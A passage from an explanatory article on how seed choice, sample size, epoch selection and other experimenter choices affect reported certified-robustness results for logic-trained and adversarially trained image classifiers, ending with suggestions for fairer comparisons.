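| Ordinary | MNIST, 0.007 | proof | 10 | 54.3 ± 28.9 |
| Ordinary | Mars frost, 0.0009 | proof | 10 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| DL2 | MNIST, 0.2 | proof | 5 | 10.4 ± 21.6 |
| QLL | MNIST, 0.2 | proof | 5 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| QLL | MNIST, 0.2 | attack | 5 | 67.8 ± 4.0 |
| PGD-based | CIFAR-10, 0.03 | attack | 4 | 43.1 ± 0.6 |
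| IBP | MNIST, 0.3 | proof | 3 | 93.8 ± 0.1 |
| IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | proof | 3 | 55.3 ± 0.7 |

Small differences in the training recipe can affect robustness more than the seed does. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes an attempt to repeat a published adversarial training result with the same architecture, loss and number of epochs. The new network reached 59.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.58% in the original paper. The 3.66-point gap is about six times the standard deviation between seeds in the 2021 experiment.

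### Choosing a lucky seed

Le and Cao object to training ten networks and deploying the best, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune and the advantage may not carry over to new images. To check, they split their 100 images into two halves and compared each network's proof rates on both. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half did well on the other. On the Mars pictures, the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, depending on the budget.

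With only ten networks, the low correlation of 0.311 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. Choosing the best network is reasonable for deployment if a fresh set of images confirms the choice, but it makes comparisons of training methods misleading, especially if one method gets more attempts than another.

### Sampling error

A proof rate from 100 images is an estimate of the rate on the whole test set. If the true rate is p, its standard error is

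√( p(1 − p) / 100 )

With a random sample of 100 images, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a rate of 50% and 3 points at 10%. A measured rate of zero is also uncertain. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of this size would still contain no provable images about 5% of the time.

For QLL on MNIST, the choice of seeds contributes more uncertainty than the choice of images. The average over five seeds has a standard error of 23.2/√5, or 10.4 points. Using only 100 images contributes at most 5 points. Treated as independent and added in quadrature, the two give a total standard error of at most about 11.5 points. Verifying all 10,000 test images would remove almost all of the uncertainty from the choice of images but leave the 10.4 points from the seeds.

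QLL leads DL2 by 35.6 points on this rule. A standard 95% interval that accounts only for variation between seeds runs from about 3 to 68 points. The interval is only a rough guide because it assumes roughly bell-shaped results, and DL2's clearly aren't. Still, the evidence that QLL is ahead is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of lead.

A paired comparison of QLL and DL2 might narrow the interval. The baseline, Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks have identical results on the *not both* dice rule, which suggests that every logic started from the same five seeds. If so, subtracting DL2's result from QLL's for each seed would cancel any variation the two share, but this requires the results of the individual runs.

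### A perfect score on the dice

*Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, an early poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, reports results for a smoothed logic that preceded QLL. Marabou proved the dice rule for 66 of 66 images with the smoothed logic, 0 of 49 with DL2 and 0 of 66 with the baseline. The test set contained 69 images, so these counts leave out three timeouts for the smoothed logic and 20 for DL2.

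The poster uses the *not both* rule, the easier of the two dice rules in the 2026 paper. There, QLL averaged between 69.7% and 82.9% over five seeds, depending on its softness setting.

The poster also used a larger perturbation budget than the later study (ε = 16/255 compared with 4/255), so its perfect score surprisingly came from the harder test. Training with a larger budget may have helped, and the earlier networks were more accurate, at about 91% compared with 84%. The logic and test images differed too, and the poster gives only one result per logic, without the spread between seeds. The later averages therefore neither confirm nor refute the perfect score.

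Even taken alone, 66 out of 66 doesn't establish a rate of 100%. If the true rate were 95.6%, a random sample of 66 images would contain no failures about 5% of the time.

### Choices made by the experimenter

The best weighting of two losses depends on the perturbation budget. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 0.01 on the interval loss at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at ε = 8/255. On MNIST, the best weights were 0.02 at ε = 0.1 and 0.5 at ε = 0.3. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues instead kept the constraint's share of the gradient the same across all logics, rules and budgets. This treats the logics equally, but the chosen share may suit some better than others.

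The perturbation budget used in training can differ from the one used in testing. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues trained every method at ε = 0.2. Kaulen and colleagues found that scaling up the training budget strongly affects the balance between clean and certified accuracy. The 2026 proof rates at half the budget come from networks trained, in effect, at twice the tested budget. QLL's 88.2% at ε = 0.1 might have been lower with training at ε = 0.1.

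The number of random restarts in the training attack ranged from 2 to 70 across the studies by Flinkow and colleagues, so differences between their results may reflect the strength of the attack as much as the logic. A stronger attack doesn't always help. Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP usually did best with a single attack step, and that more steps lowered its certified accuracy.

In the small networks that Flinkow and colleagues verified in 2024, a ReLU followed each of the two convolutional layers, while their 2026 paper describes a ReLU only after the first. A verifier has fewer cases to split when a network has fewer ReLUs, so proof rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable, even where the rules are similar.

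Kaulen and colleagues cut the verification time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 and got the same trade-off curves. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the total time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. But those networks came from certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. Marabou often ran out of time on logic-trained networks, so a longer limit could change their results considerably.

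Reported results depend on how the epoch is chosen. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues reported the epoch with the highest product of accuracy and constraint security on the test set, out of the last five. In 2025 they chose from the last ten and included constraint accuracy in the product. If a score fluctuates randomly from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will be about 2.3 points too high on average and the best of ten about 3.1. The bias is smaller if neighbouring epochs have similar scores. Choosing the best epoch also favours unstable methods, and it can favour epochs in which the attack happened to work badly.

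Keeping a separate validation set for such choices avoids this bias. Some of the drop that Kaulen and colleagues saw with validation images could be due to a smaller training set, because they set aside a fifth of the training images for validation and may not have trained on them.

In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues concluded that the number of such settings makes it difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify the best logic for arbitrary rules, datasets and networks. They suggested asking which properties of a logic each kind of rule needs.

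### What a fair comparison should report

A single score per method hides most of this variation. A fair comparison would test every network at several perturbation budgets, from one where the ordinary network usually passes to one where nearly all networks fail, and report the number of proofs, counterexamples and timeouts at each. Testing several budgets can also settle some timeouts, because a proof at one budget also holds at every smaller budget, and a counterexample remains valid at every larger one.

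Researchers should put the same effort into tuning each method and test it at a range of loss weights, so that readers can compare robustness at equal clean accuracy. The controls should include both ordinary and adversarial training. Researchers should make all choices on validation images, fix the final epoch in advance, and publish every run.

Verification time limits how many tests researchers can run, so it matters how they divide those tests between seeds and images. Suppose they have time for 2,000 verifier runs per method, and that results vary across seeds as much as they did for QLL on MNIST. Testing five networks, each trained from a different seed, on the same 400 images would give a standard error of about 10.7 points. Testing twenty networks on the same 100 images would give about 7.2. If each of the twenty seeds instead had its own random set of 100 images, used for every method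 being compared, the standard error would fall to about 5.3 points with the same number of runs.
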